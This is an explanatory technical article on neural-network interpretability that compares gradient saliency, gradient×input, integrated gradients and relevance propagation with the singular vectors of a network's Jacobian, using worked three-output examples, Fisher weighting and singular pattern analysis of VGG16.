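# Jacobian singular vectors compared with gradient saliency and attribution methods

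## What gradients, attributions and singular vectors each compute

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier turns pixel values into a score for each class, and a weather model turns the state of the atmosphere at many points into its state some hours later. Training sets the network's weights, often many millions of them, but a person can learn little from the weights alone about why a particular photograph scored high as a cat. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which take one input and rank its parts, or patterns in it, by how much they matter to the result.

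With most of these methods, the user picks a single output, such as the score for "cat", and gets a map over the pixels that is meant to explain it. A less common approach takes all the outputs together and looks for the input patterns that change them most. Both approaches start from the same derivatives, and they are easiest to compare when those derivatives are arranged in a matrix.

### The Jacobian

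Let a network f have d inputs, x₁ to x_d, and m outputs, f₁ to f_m. Its Jacobian at the input x, written J(x) or just J, is the matrix with m rows and d columns whose entry in row c and column j is ∂f_c/∂xⱼ: the rate at which output c changes when input j changes and the other inputs stay put. For a classifier with 1,000 classes and colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, J has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Add a small change δ to the input, and the outputs change by about Jδ:

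f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

For one large family of networks this is exact over a whole region of input space. The family uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which lets positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and b₁ and b₂ are vectors of constants, the biases. At any particular x some hidden units are on and the others are off. Let M be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. At this x the ReLU does the same thing as multiplication by M, so

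f(x) = W₂M(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂MW₁)x + (W₂Mb₁ + b₂)

If J is the first bracket and b is the second, the network is f(x) = Jx + b. As x moves, J and b stay constant until some unit crosses zero, which changes M and therefore J and b. Deeper networks only add more masks, so that J = WₙMₙ₋₁Wₙ₋₁⋯M₁W₁. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) write the gradient of an output as the transpose of this product.

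The regions can be small, since a deep network has many units and a modest change of input may flip some of them. Networks with smooth components, such as the sigmoid function, still have a Jacobian at each input, but Jδ is then generally only a first-order approximation of the change in output. Part of the output may also come from b, which J does not include.

### Gradient saliency

Row c of the Jacobian is the gradient of output c, and gradient saliency shows that row as a picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out the version for deep image classifiers, and noted that Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar technique to Bayesian classification in 2010. They reasoned from a linear classifier, whose score for class c is w_cᵀx + b_c. There the size of each weight tells how much the corresponding pixel counts. A deep network has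 no such fixed weights, so they used the derivative of the class score at the image in hand:

saliency of input j = |∂f_c/∂xⱼ|

The saliency map for a colour image uses the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network.

The "score" here is the logit, the number for a class before the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities. A network can raise the probability of "cat" by lowering its score for "dog", so the gradient of a probability combines the gradients of many logits. Using the logit instead means that the saliency map comes from a single row of the Jacobian of the logits.

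Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to produce bounding boxes, which they entered in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. They got a top-5 error of 46.4% with a network that had never trained on bounding boxes, while the winner, which had, got 29.9%. The gradient evidently carries information about where the object is, but it is harder to tell how much from the error rate, because they used colour segmentation to extend each map over the rest of the object before drawing the box.

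### Sensitivity and attribution

A gradient describes how a small change to the input would change the output, but people who ask for an explanation often want to know how much each part of the present input contributed to the result. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with an investment example. Suppose that two investments x₁ and x₂ grow in ten years to a total of 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an investor with one more dollar should put it in the second. If the investor holds $100,000 of the first and $1,000 of the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for $10,000, so the ranking by contribution is the reverse of the ranking by gradient, though both are correct.

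The vocabulary for this is inconsistent. Ancona and colleagues use the terms local and global attribution. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, use sensitivity and saliency, and under their terms the 2013 "saliency map" counts as sensitivity. Sensitivity and attribution are plainer terms. Sensitivity is what a small change would do, and attribution is a division of one output's value (or its change from some baseline) among the inputs.

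The simplest attribution is the calculation behind the investor's $105,000. Gradient×input multiplies each input by its derivative:

attribution to input j = xⱼ · ∂f_c/∂xⱼ

Gradient × input is row c of J·diag(x), the Jacobian with each column scaled by the value of the corresponding input. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) argues for the extra factor on the grounds that, if a pixel value records the presence of a feature, the feature should count as relevant only when it is present and the classifier reacts to it. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed the method in 2016 to produce sharper maps. Ancona and colleagues caution that it remains unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph itself, since it is one of the two factors.

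Inside one linear region of a ReLU network, the attributions to all the inputs sum to row c of J times x, which equals f_c(x) − b_c. They sum to the full output f_c(x) only when b_c is zero.

### Integrated gradients

Gradient×input fails where the function has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient×input gives the input no credit, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

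Their remedy is to choose a baseline input x′, such as a black image, walk in a straight line from x′ to x, and average the gradient on the way:

attribution to input j = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

In the example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from the baseline to the input and 0 for the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the input gets an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. For any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, the attributions sum to f_c(x) − f_c(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a sum over roughly 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

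Integrated gradients uses the Jacobian averaged along the path from the baseline x′ to the input x, J̄ = ∫₀¹ J(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα. It takes row c of J̄ and multiplies each entry by xⱼ − x′ⱼ. J̄ depends on the baseline, and it can differ considerably from J(x) because the path may cross many regions where the network behaves differently than it does at x. If the whole path lies in one region, J̄ equals J(x), and with a baseline of zero integrated gradients then reduces to gradient×input.

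Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics gives each input half, because it averages over every order in which the inputs could be changed from the baseline to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between these results is "somewhat subjective", though they also argue from axioms that the straight path used by integrated gradients is the canonical one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It offers four new sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies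 within a class of attribution methods.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) reaches an attribution by another route. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from a conservation law. The value of the chosen output is the total "relevance", and a backward pass shares it out layer by layer, ideally with nothing lost or added. Write aᵢ for the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ for the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer, and zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ for the total that arrives at j. The basic rule gives unit i a share of the relevance of j in proportion to its part in that total:

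Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

This gives each pixel one number, for one output. To explain a second class, a user has to run the pass again from that class's score, as *What is relevant in a text document?* describes for text classifiers.

On a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives exactly gradient×input. The relevance of output c is f_c, which has the form Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f_c/∂aⱼ, a unit's activation times the derivative of the output with respect to it. If every unit in a layer has relevance of this form, substituting it into the rule produces the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ, which is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off, the same as the slope of the ReLU. The rule then gives aᵢ times the chain-rule expression for ∂f_c/∂aᵢ, so the same form holds one layer down and, by repetition, at the pixels. Ancona and colleagues prove that the equality also holds with biases in the denominator, but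 the biases then absorb some of the relevance, so the map need not sum to the output.

Because of this equality, gradient×input and basic LRP share a limitation. Bach and colleagues observe that the evidence for a handwritten 1 includes the absence of the bar that would make it a 7. If blank pixels have the value zero, both methods give them zero attribution, however strongly the network responds to the missing bar.

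With other activation functions, aⱼ/zⱼ is no longer the slope. For the hyperbolic tangent, it is the average slope between zero and zⱼ, which is a reasonable substitute. The sigmoid is not zero at zero, so the ratio grows without limit as zⱼ approaches zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that the resulting maps were not meaningful. In general, basic LRP multiplies the input by row c of a matrix built like J, with each unit's slope replaced by the ratio of its output to its input.

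Other LRP rules substitute a different matrix. A common one keeps only the positive contributions aᵢwᵢⱼ and divides by their sum. Each layer's matrix then has no negative entries, and the product of such matrices can give nearly the same map for every class. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the more general objection that two networks which compute the same function should get the same attributions. J and J̄ meet this condition because they depend only on the function, but LRP in general does not because its ratios do not obey the chain rule. The objection does not apply where the basic rule coincides with gradient×input. In other cases, a row of the substitute matrix depends partly on how the network implements the function.

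All these attributions agree on a linear model, and Ancona and colleagues show that any of them can predict the effect of removing an arbitrary set of inputs only if the model is linear. One number per input cannot represent how inputs interact. Any judgement of an attribution's quality therefore has to name the test used. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, as judged by a stated test. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes one such test, which removes the highest-scoring features and checks that the network's performance falls sharply.

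A randomisation test, often called a sanity check, scrambles the network's weights or its training labels to test whether the explanation changes. Adebayo and colleagues proposed one version in 2018. Sixt and colleagues describe that version and point out that a method that ignores the last layer cannot faithfully explain the prediction.

### The singular value decomposition

Each method so far needs someone to choose c. The singular value decomposition (SVD), which mathematicians have had since the 1870s, needs no such choice. Every matrix J has a factorisation

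J = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are input patterns v₁, v₂ and so on, each with as many entries as the input, each of length 1, and all at right angles to one another. These are the right singular vectors. The columns of U, the left singular vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, are combinations of outputs, also of length 1 and at right angles. Σ has the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The parts fit together as

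J·vᵢ = σᵢ·uᵢ

A small input step along vᵢ moves the outputs along uᵢ by σᵢ times the step's length, and U(c,i) is the component of uᵢ for output c. Among all steps of the same small length, one along v₁ moves the outputs furthest. Each later vᵢ gives the largest movement among steps orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

"Furthest" here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the outputs, so v₁ depends on which outputs are included and on their units. If a weather model returns pressure in pascals instead of hectopascals, the pressure rows of its Jacobian are 100 times larger, and v₁ may be a different pattern. The gradient of any single output would at most change in scale. In a classifier, v₁ computed on the logits can be a pattern that raises every logit by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

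Flipping the signs of vᵢ and uᵢ together leaves their product unchanged, so red and blue in a picture of v₁ have no fixed meaning unless one also looks at u₁. When two singular values are equal, only the plane spanned by their vectors is determined, and any two perpendicular directions in that plane can serve as the singular vectors.

The singular vectors of J describe sensitivity, meaning possible changes near x, and don't divide the current output among the inputs. Comparing v₁ with a gradient×input map therefore mixes two differences, because v₁
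 takes all outputs into account rather than one and describes sensitivity rather than attribution. The attribution counterpart would be the SVD of J·diag(x), whose right singular vectors are generally not those of J multiplied elementwise by the input.

### Each gradient is a mixture of singular vectors

Take row c on both sides of J = UΣVᵀ. On the left stands the gradient of output c, and on the right a sum over singular vectors:

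∇f_c = Σᵢ σᵢ · U(c,i) · vᵢ

The gradient of output c is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's right singular vectors. The weight on the i-th vector is σᵢU(c,i), where the singular value σᵢ is the same for every output and U(c,i) is specific to output c.

The identity also gives the exact degree of agreement between a gradient and the top singular vector. Since the vᵢ have length 1 and stand at right angles, the squared length of the gradient is Σᵢ σᵢ²U(c,i)², and the cosine of the angle between the gradient and v₁ is

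cos(∇f_c, v₁) = σ₁U(c,1) / ‖∇f_c‖

A value near 1 or −1 means that the two pictures match, up to sign. This happens when σ₁U(c,1) is much larger in magnitude than the other terms combined. A large σ₁ doesn't guarantee a match, because an output with U(c,1) = 0 has a gradient perpendicular to v₁ whatever the size of σ₁. If σ₂ and all later singular values are zero, every output has the same gradient except for scale and sign, so the choice of output hardly matters.

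With a single output, the gradient and v₁ point in the same direction. In the investment example, the Jacobian has one row, the gradient (1.05, 10). Its only non-zero singular value is the length of that row, about 10.05, and v₁ is the row divided by its length, about (0.10, 0.99). The two directions can therefore differ only when there are several outputs.

Because Jᵀuᵢ = σᵢvᵢ, each right singular vector with σᵢ > 0 is in turn a weighted sum of the gradients of all the outputs, vᵢ = (1/σᵢ) Σ_c U(c,i)∇f_c. The m gradients together make up J, so the SVD can be computed from them. Gradient saliency puts all the weight on the output the user chose, while the weights for v₁ come from u₁, which is determined by the Jacobian.

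The identity holds for signed gradients but not for the absolute values shown in a saliency map. Two strong singular patterns with opposite signs at a pixel can cancel there, which leaves the pixel dark in the map of output c even though both patterns include it. For another output, with different entries in U, the same patterns may add up.

The derivation applies to any matrix, not just a Jacobian. Each row of the averaged matrix J̄ behind integrated gradients is therefore a linear combination of J̄'s own right singular vectors, and the same is true of the matrices that LRP rules substitute for J. These singular vectors may be very different from those of J.

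## A three-output example: when a gradient and the top singular vector disagree

A classifier has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three logits, f₁ = 3x₁, f₂ = 3x₁ and f₃ = 4x₂. Its Jacobian has the rows (3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4) at every input. At the input (1, 1) the logits are 3, 3 and 4, so the classifier predicts class 3. This example, its variants and the calculations below don't come from a published source, but readers can check them all by hand.

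The gradient of the winning logit is (0, 4), so a saliency map would show only x₂. Gradient×input also gives (0, 4), and so do basic LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline, because the three methods coincide on a linear model.

The top right singular vector is (1, 0), which points along the other input, x₁. A unit step in x₁ changes the logits by (3, 3, 0), which has length √(3² + 3²) = √18 ≈ 4.24. A unit step in x₂ changes them by (0, 0, 4), which has length 4. These two changes are at right angles, so a unit step in a mixed direction produces a change with length between 4 and 4.24. So σ₁ ≈ 4.24, with v₁ = (1, 0) and u₁ ≈ (0.71, 0.71, 0), and σ₂ = 4, with v₂ = (0, 1) and u₂ = (0, 0, 1).

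x₁ comes out on top only because two outputs share it. If the designer merges classes 1 and 2, the rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) remain, and v₁ becomes (0, 1), in line with the gradient of f₃. In the same way, a label set with two similar breeds of dog in place of a single "dog" could change v₁ for a photograph of a cat, even if the "cat" logit and its gradient stayed exactly as they were.

The sum of squares is also a choice. Someone who cares about the largest movement of any one logit would pick x₂, which moves f₃ by 4, over x₁, which moves no logit by more than 3. Someone who adds up the absolute movements would pick the mixed direction (0.83, 0.55). Weather forecasters choose the norm explicitly when they compute singular vectors, but with a classifier it is easy to use the default without noticing.

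### When the two must agree

The cosine between class c's gradient and v₁ is σ₁U(c,1)/‖∇f_c‖. Class 3 has U(3,1) = 0, so its gradient is perpendicular to v₁. Classes 1 and 2 have U(c,1) ≈ 0.71, and their gradient (3, 0) lies along v₁. At a single input, a network can therefore have saliency maps that match the top singular vector for some outputs and are perpendicular to it for another.

A bound covers the cases in between. Let θ be the angle between ∇f_c and v₁, and φ the angle between u₁ and the axis of output c, both measured without regard to sign. The part of the gradient along v₁ has length σ₁|U(c,1)| = σ₁ cos φ. The rest has length at most σ₂ sin φ, because no later singular value exceeds σ₂ and a row of U has length at most 1. Dividing gives

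tan θ ≤ (σ₂/σ₁) · tan φ

So the gradient must lie close to v₁ if output c makes up nearly all of u₁, or if σ₁/σ₂ is much larger than tan φ. That ratio has to be very large when there are many outputs. If u₁ spreads evenly over 1,000 classes, |U(c,1)| is about 0.032 and tan φ is about 32. Even with σ₁ ten times σ₂, the bound allows an angle of up to 72 degrees between the gradient and v₁, and guaranteeing an angle of at most 10 degrees takes a ratio of about 180. These are worst-case angles, and most gradients may lie closer to v₁.

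### Changes of units

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, calls questions like whether x₁ or x₂ is the right explanation "usually ill-posed", because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. We can still test whether an explanation changes when we alter the network and its data in ways that preserve the predictions. An explanation that does change needs to be justified. The table shows how three such alterations affect the example.

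| Change | Gradient of f₃ | v₁ | Gradient×input for f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 4) | (1, 0) | (0, 4) |
| x₂ in a unit 1.1 times as large | (0, 4.4) | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| 10x₂ added to every logit | (0, 14) | (0.15, 0.99) | (0, 14) |
| Both inputs lowered by 1, biases adjusted | (0, 4) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The top singular vector depends on the units of the inputs. Making the unit for x₂ 1.1 times larger multiplies column 2 of the Jacobian by 1.1, so a unit step in x₂ moves the logits by 4.4, more than the 4.24 for x₁. The top singular vector then switches from x₁ to x₂. Gradient×input stays the same because the value of x₂ falls from 1 to 0.909 while its derivative rises from 4 to 4.4. The raw gradient also depends on units. Here it only gets longer, but a gradient with two non-zero entries would also change direction.

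*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) makes this an axiom called affine scale invariance, under which a feature's attribution should not depend on its unit or zero point. In their example, a temperature input should get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Under the axiom, the baseline is converted along with the input. Suppose the output rises by 2 per degree Celsius, the temperature is 20 °C and the baseline is 0 °C. Integrated gradients gives 2 × 20 = 40. In Fahrenheit the slope is about 1.11, the input 68 and the baseline 32, so the attribution is 1.11 × (68 − 32), which is again about 40. Gradient×input has no baseline to convert, so its attribution goes from 40 to about 76. The shifted zero point causes this change; a change of unit alone would leave the attribution at 40. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this axiom and a symmetry condition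 in one of their characterisations of integrated gradients.

How much the choice of units affects singular vectors depends on the inputs. Pixels share a unit, so the problem is mild for images unless the colour channels are scaled differently. If the inputs are temperatures and pressures, v₁ can reflect little more than the units, because multiplying any nonzero column of J by a large enough factor makes that input dominate. Taking the SVD of J·diag(x) instead removes the dependence on units, because the factors cancel within each column, but the result still depends on where each input's zero lies. In the example, the top singular vector of J·diag(x) is (1, 0) in either unit.

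### One function added to every logit

The softmax exponentiates the logits and divides by the total, so an amount added to every logit cancels, even if it varies with the input. Adding g(x) = 10x₂ to all three logits of the example therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged at every input, and at (1, 1) they are still 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. But the rows of the Jacobian become (3, 10), (3, 10) and (0, 14), the top singular vector turns to about (0.15, 0.99), and all three gradients now lie within 9 degrees of it. Saliency and v₁ now agree for every class, but only because of g, which has no effect on the predictions.

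Other choices of g cause different problems. For example, g(x) = −4x₂ makes the gradient of f₃ zero, so the saliency map for the winning class is blank.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this freedom to argue against logit gradients in general. Since g is arbitrary, they conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, applied the manipulation to the image classifier VGG19. They increased every logit by ten times the total activation at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, then computed maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the features in that layer. The logit maps shifted from the football or the dog to the top-left corner of the picture, while the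 probability maps did not change. Lerma and Lucas show only a few pictures, but the result follows from the algebra, so it doesn't need statistical support.

Apart from weight decay, ordinary training doesn't push a network's last layer toward a large shared component or away from an existing one. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that the derivative of the usual training loss with respect to logit c is p_c − t_c, where p_c is the predicted probability and t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of the last layer's weight rows at its random starting value, which is small when there are many classes. Weight decay shrinks this average.

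The gradients of logits often look like the object in the picture, even though they could be anything. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier contains an implicit model of what images of each class look like. We can read exp(f_c(x)) as proportional to the joint probability density of image x and class c. The softmax then follows from Bayes' rule, and for equally common classes the gradient of a logit points toward images more typical of the class. Adding g changes this density but not the class probabilities.

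They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with an 18-layer network that got 78.0% accuracy. They retrained the network separately with three penalties. The first pulls the implicit density toward the real one (score matching), the second pushes it away, and the third only keeps the gradients small. To check the densities, they generated images by gradient ascent on a logit and asked a separate classifier to recognise them. It recognised 59% of the images from the original network, 73% after score matching, 16% after its reverse and 80% after the small-gradient penalty. Gradients from the score-matched and small-gradient networks were also better at identifying pixels that can be removed without reducing accuracy.

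The results fit the hypothesis, but smoothness may account for part of the effect, because the small-gradient network did best on the generated images even though its training had no density objective. Gradients from those two networks also identified the original network's dispensable pixels better than its own gradients did, which supports the view that such maps describe images as much as they describe a particular classifier. Srinivas and Fleuret advise either not using logit gradients for interpretation or using them only on networks with one of the two helpful penalties. They don't offer loss gradients as a safe substitute. A ripple of height 0.001 with 10,000 radians per unit of input hardly changes the loss, but it can change each derivative by 10. This objection is weaker than the one about logits, because the ripple alters the predictions slightly and the softmax shift does not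 alter them at all.

### Centring and Fisher weighting

Subtracting an average of the rows from every row removes the shared function. In the example, the mean row is (2, 1.33), and the centred rows are (1, −1.33), (1, −1.33) and (−2, 2.67). All three are multiples of (0.6, −0.8), so the centred matrix has rank one, its top right singular vector is (0.6, −0.8), and the disagreement is gone. The version with 10x₂ added gives the same centred matrix.

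Class 3 leads by 4x₂ − 3x₁, and the new direction gives the quickest way to erase that lead, which is to raise x₁ by 3 units for every 4 units x₂ is lowered. The gradient of f₃ left out x₁, which affects the lead through the rival logits, and v₁ left out x₂.

The disagreement disappears here because classes 1 and 2 have the same gradient, which leaves only one difference between classes to explain. This always happens with two classes, but not always with three. If row 2 is instead (−3, 0), the logits at (1, 1) are 3, −3 and 4. The centred rows are then (3, −1.33), (−3, −1.33) and (0, 2.67), and v₁ is (1, 0), at right angles to the centred gradient of class 3. v₁ now represents the contrast between classes 1 and 2, but hardly anyone would want class 2 in the explanation, since its probability is only 0.0007.

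Weighting the classes by their probabilities deals with this. Let ḡ = Σ_c p_c∇f_c be the average gradient with the probabilities as weights. The Fisher information of the input is the matrix

F = Σ_c p_c (∇f_c − ḡ)(∇f_c − ḡ)ᵀ

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the Fisher information matrix F as the variance of the logit gradients under the network's own probabilities. For a small step δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, which measures how far apart the two distributions are, is about ½δᵀFδ. The eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction that changes the predicted distribution most. It is also the top right singular vector of the Jacobian after subtracting the probability-weighted mean gradient ḡ from each row and multiplying row c by √p_c. This method still uses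 the SVD, but it measures only changes in the probabilities instead of the sum of squared logit changes.

In the variant with the row (−3, 0), the top Fisher direction is (0.60, −0.80) to two decimals, and the gradient of class 3's log-probability lies along the same line to within a fraction of a degree. In the original example, the direction is exactly (0.6, −0.8). A step of length 0.1 along v₁ of the plain Jacobian, which raises x₁, lowers the probability of class 3 from 0.58 to 0.50. From the same starting point, a step of that length along the logit gradient, which lowers x₂, reduces the probability to 0.48, and one along the Fisher direction reduces it to 0.45.

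Using the gradient of a probability instead of a logit also repairs the single-output side of the comparison. By the formula in Lerma and Lucas's paper on softmax scores, this gradient is ∇p_c = p_c(∇f_c − ḡ), so it involves every logit and the shared function g cancels. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes it as a weighted contrast between the target class and the others. The review adds that the work it re-examined judged its explanations by class probability alone, which is very close to what the contrastive method differentiates. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits because the gradient of a probability mixes classes. Given the freedom in g, this mixing seems more like a requirement than a flaw, at least for someone who wants to know why this class won and not another.

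The drawback of using the probability p_c is that its gradient shrinks toward zero as p_c approaches 1. Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities in general, but allow logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. They also tried the logarithm of the probability, which gave Grad-CAM maps that hardly differed from those for the probability.

Fisher weighting has a related weakness. Zhang and colleagues take a small F to mean that a region is stable. But if we multiply all the logits of the original example by 10, the largest eigenvalue of F falls from 6.1 to 0.23 because the network has become so confident. Every input keeps its winning class, and the nearest point where class 3 loses is still 0.2 away. The eigenvector's direction doesn't change either, so it seems safer to trust the eigenvector than to treat its eigenvalue as a measure of stability.

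Computing F is feasible for large classifiers. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) used its top eigenvector to fool image classifiers. On ImageNet, a full eigendecomposition was infeasible, but repeated multiplication by F took about 48 seconds, and randomly sampling the classes cut this to about 3 seconds. *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (2026) uses the same eigenvector for interpretation, and a decoder translates it into recognisable features. In its test with the digits 1 and 7, the angle of the vertical stroke mattered most where the classifier was slightly uncertain.

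Centring and Fisher weighting adjust only for the outputs, so the result still depends on the units of the inputs. The effect is smaller in this example. A factor of 1.1 on x₂ turns (0.6, −0.8) to (0.56, −0.83), whereas it rotated the plain v₁ by a right angle. Neither correction suits a network without a softmax, because a shift shared by all the outputs is then a real change, as when a denoiser returns a brighter image.

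### A shift of the inputs

The last line of the table comes from a test in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017). The test adds a constant vector m to every input and subtracts Wm from the first layer's bias, where W is that layer's weight matrix. The hidden units receive the same totals as before, so the outputs and the Jacobian do not change, and singular vectors and raw gradients pass automatically.

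Attributions that multiply by the input can fail this test. In the example, the shift m = (−1, −1) moves the input to (0, 0), so gradient×input drops from (0, 4) to zero and the biases (3, 3, 4) account for all the logits. Integrated gradients also drops to zero if its baseline stays at zero, but its attribution remains (0, 4) if the baseline moves to (−1, −1) with the data.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST handwritten digits, using a three-layer network with 98.3% accuracy. They shifted the pixel values from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. The maps from gradient×input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all changed. The map from integrated gradients with a black baseline stayed the same, because the baseline shifted with the input. The black baseline failed when the shift, m, was a chequerboard. They also chose an m, small enough to leave the digit visible,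 that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the attribution for a digit.

A defender of integrated gradients can argue that the chequerboard result is unfair, because its "black" baseline is a uniform image of the dataset's lowest pixel value, which no longer corresponds to the old black image after a patterned shift. Sundararajan and Najmi's axiom applies the chequerboard to the baseline too, which leaves the attribution unchanged. This seems mathematically right, but it requires the user to know what preprocessing took place, and Kindermans and colleagues point out that for audio or text nobody can see from the map that something has gone wrong. The same defense doesn't work for gradient×input, because its reference point is always zero.

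### Signs and near-ties

The sign of v₁ is arbitrary, so any use of it needs a convention. Zhao and colleagues choose the sign of their eigenvector that raises the loss. A comparison with a gradient can use the absolute value of the cosine, or flip v₁ if necessary so that the chosen output rises along it. The second option fails when U(c,1) is zero, as for class 3 in the original example, where a step along v₁ in either direction leaves f₃ unchanged.

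When the top two singular values are close, as they are here with σ₁ at 4.24 and σ₂ at 4, a small change in the Jacobian can turn v₁ a long way. If row 1 changes from (3, 0) to (3, 0.3), the gradient of f₁ turns by 6 degrees and v₁ turns by 22, while the other two gradients don't change. Pictures of v₁ for two similar photographs may therefore look unrelated even though the network treats both in much the same way. It helps to report the singular values alongside the vectors, and to measure how much of a gradient lies in the space spanned by the first few vectors.

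However, a wide gap between the singular values does not prove that the top direction is meaningful. Adding 10x₂ to every logit changes the singular values to 20.1 and 2.95, which makes v₁ very stable, but v₁ then mostly reflects the added term, which the softmax discards.

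## Singular patterns of VGG16 and the randomisation tests

The examples so far had two inputs and three outputs. Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019), in *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability*, applied an SVD to VGG16, an image classifier with 1,000 outputs. They also ran randomisation tests on a smaller network to see whether the resulting patterns depend on what a network has learned. Their method, singular pattern analysis, finds the singular vectors of a matrix derived from gradients. This matrix isn't the Jacobian, which explains much of what happened in the tests.

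### From a gradient to a contribution vector

Take one neuron, either a hidden unit or an output. Its activity z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias, before any activation function. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, this activity is a linear function of the input plus a constant, just as the outputs are:

z = ŵ·x + b̂

Szymanski and colleagues call ŵ the switched weight vector and b̂ the switched bias, because both change when units switch on or off. Max pooling fits the same scheme if all units except the largest in each pool count as off. They point out that ŵ is the derivative of z with respect to the input. For a classifier output, ŵ is therefore the gradient of a logit, or one row of J. With smooth activation functions, they still take ŵ to be the gradient and b̂ to be the remainder, z − ŵ·x.

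The next step divides z among the inputs. Gradient×input would leave the bias out, so they remove the bias by moving the origin. They find the point nearest to x where the linear function ŵ·x + b̂ is zero and call it the neuron's centre:

ĉ = x − (z/‖ŵ‖²)·ŵ

Measured from there, the activity is ŵ·(x − ĉ), with no bias. The contribution of input j is

νⱼ = (xⱼ − ĉⱼ)·ŵⱼ

and the contributions sum to z. The centre does the job of a baseline, but the network and the input determine it, so the user has nothing to choose. It is a zero of the linear function only. If units switch somewhere between x and ĉ, the real network may have quite a different activity at ĉ.

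Szymanski and colleagues drew the contribution vectors of VGG16's winning class for four photographs and found that they showed the network's inner workings poorly. They blamed the format, because patterns across groups of pixels matter in an image, rather than single pixels. The SVD is meant to find those patterns.

### One set of patterns, two rankings

A layer with M neurons has M contribution vectors. Let A be the matrix with these vectors as its rows, so that it has one row per neuron and one column per input, like a Jacobian. (Szymanski and colleagues use the transpose, so their patterns are left singular vectors instead of right ones.) The SVD splits A into input patterns p₁, p₂ and so on, with singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … and a mixing coefficient h(m,i) for each neuron m and pattern i:

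contributions to neuron m = Σᵢ sᵢ · h(m,i) · pᵢ

This has the same form as the identity that expresses a gradient as a linear combination of the Jacobian's singular vectors, with contributions in place of gradients.

The same patterns can be ranked in two ways. Broad significance ranks them by sᵢ, their importance to the layer as a whole, and narrow significance ranks them by |sᵢh(m,i)|, their importance to neuron m. For example, if s₁ is 10 and s₂ is 1, and a neuron has mixing coefficients 0.01 and 0.9, its weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so p₂ ranks first for this neuron even though p₁ dominates the layer. The narrow ranking can therefore be used to explain one class while keeping the joint decomposition of all the classes.

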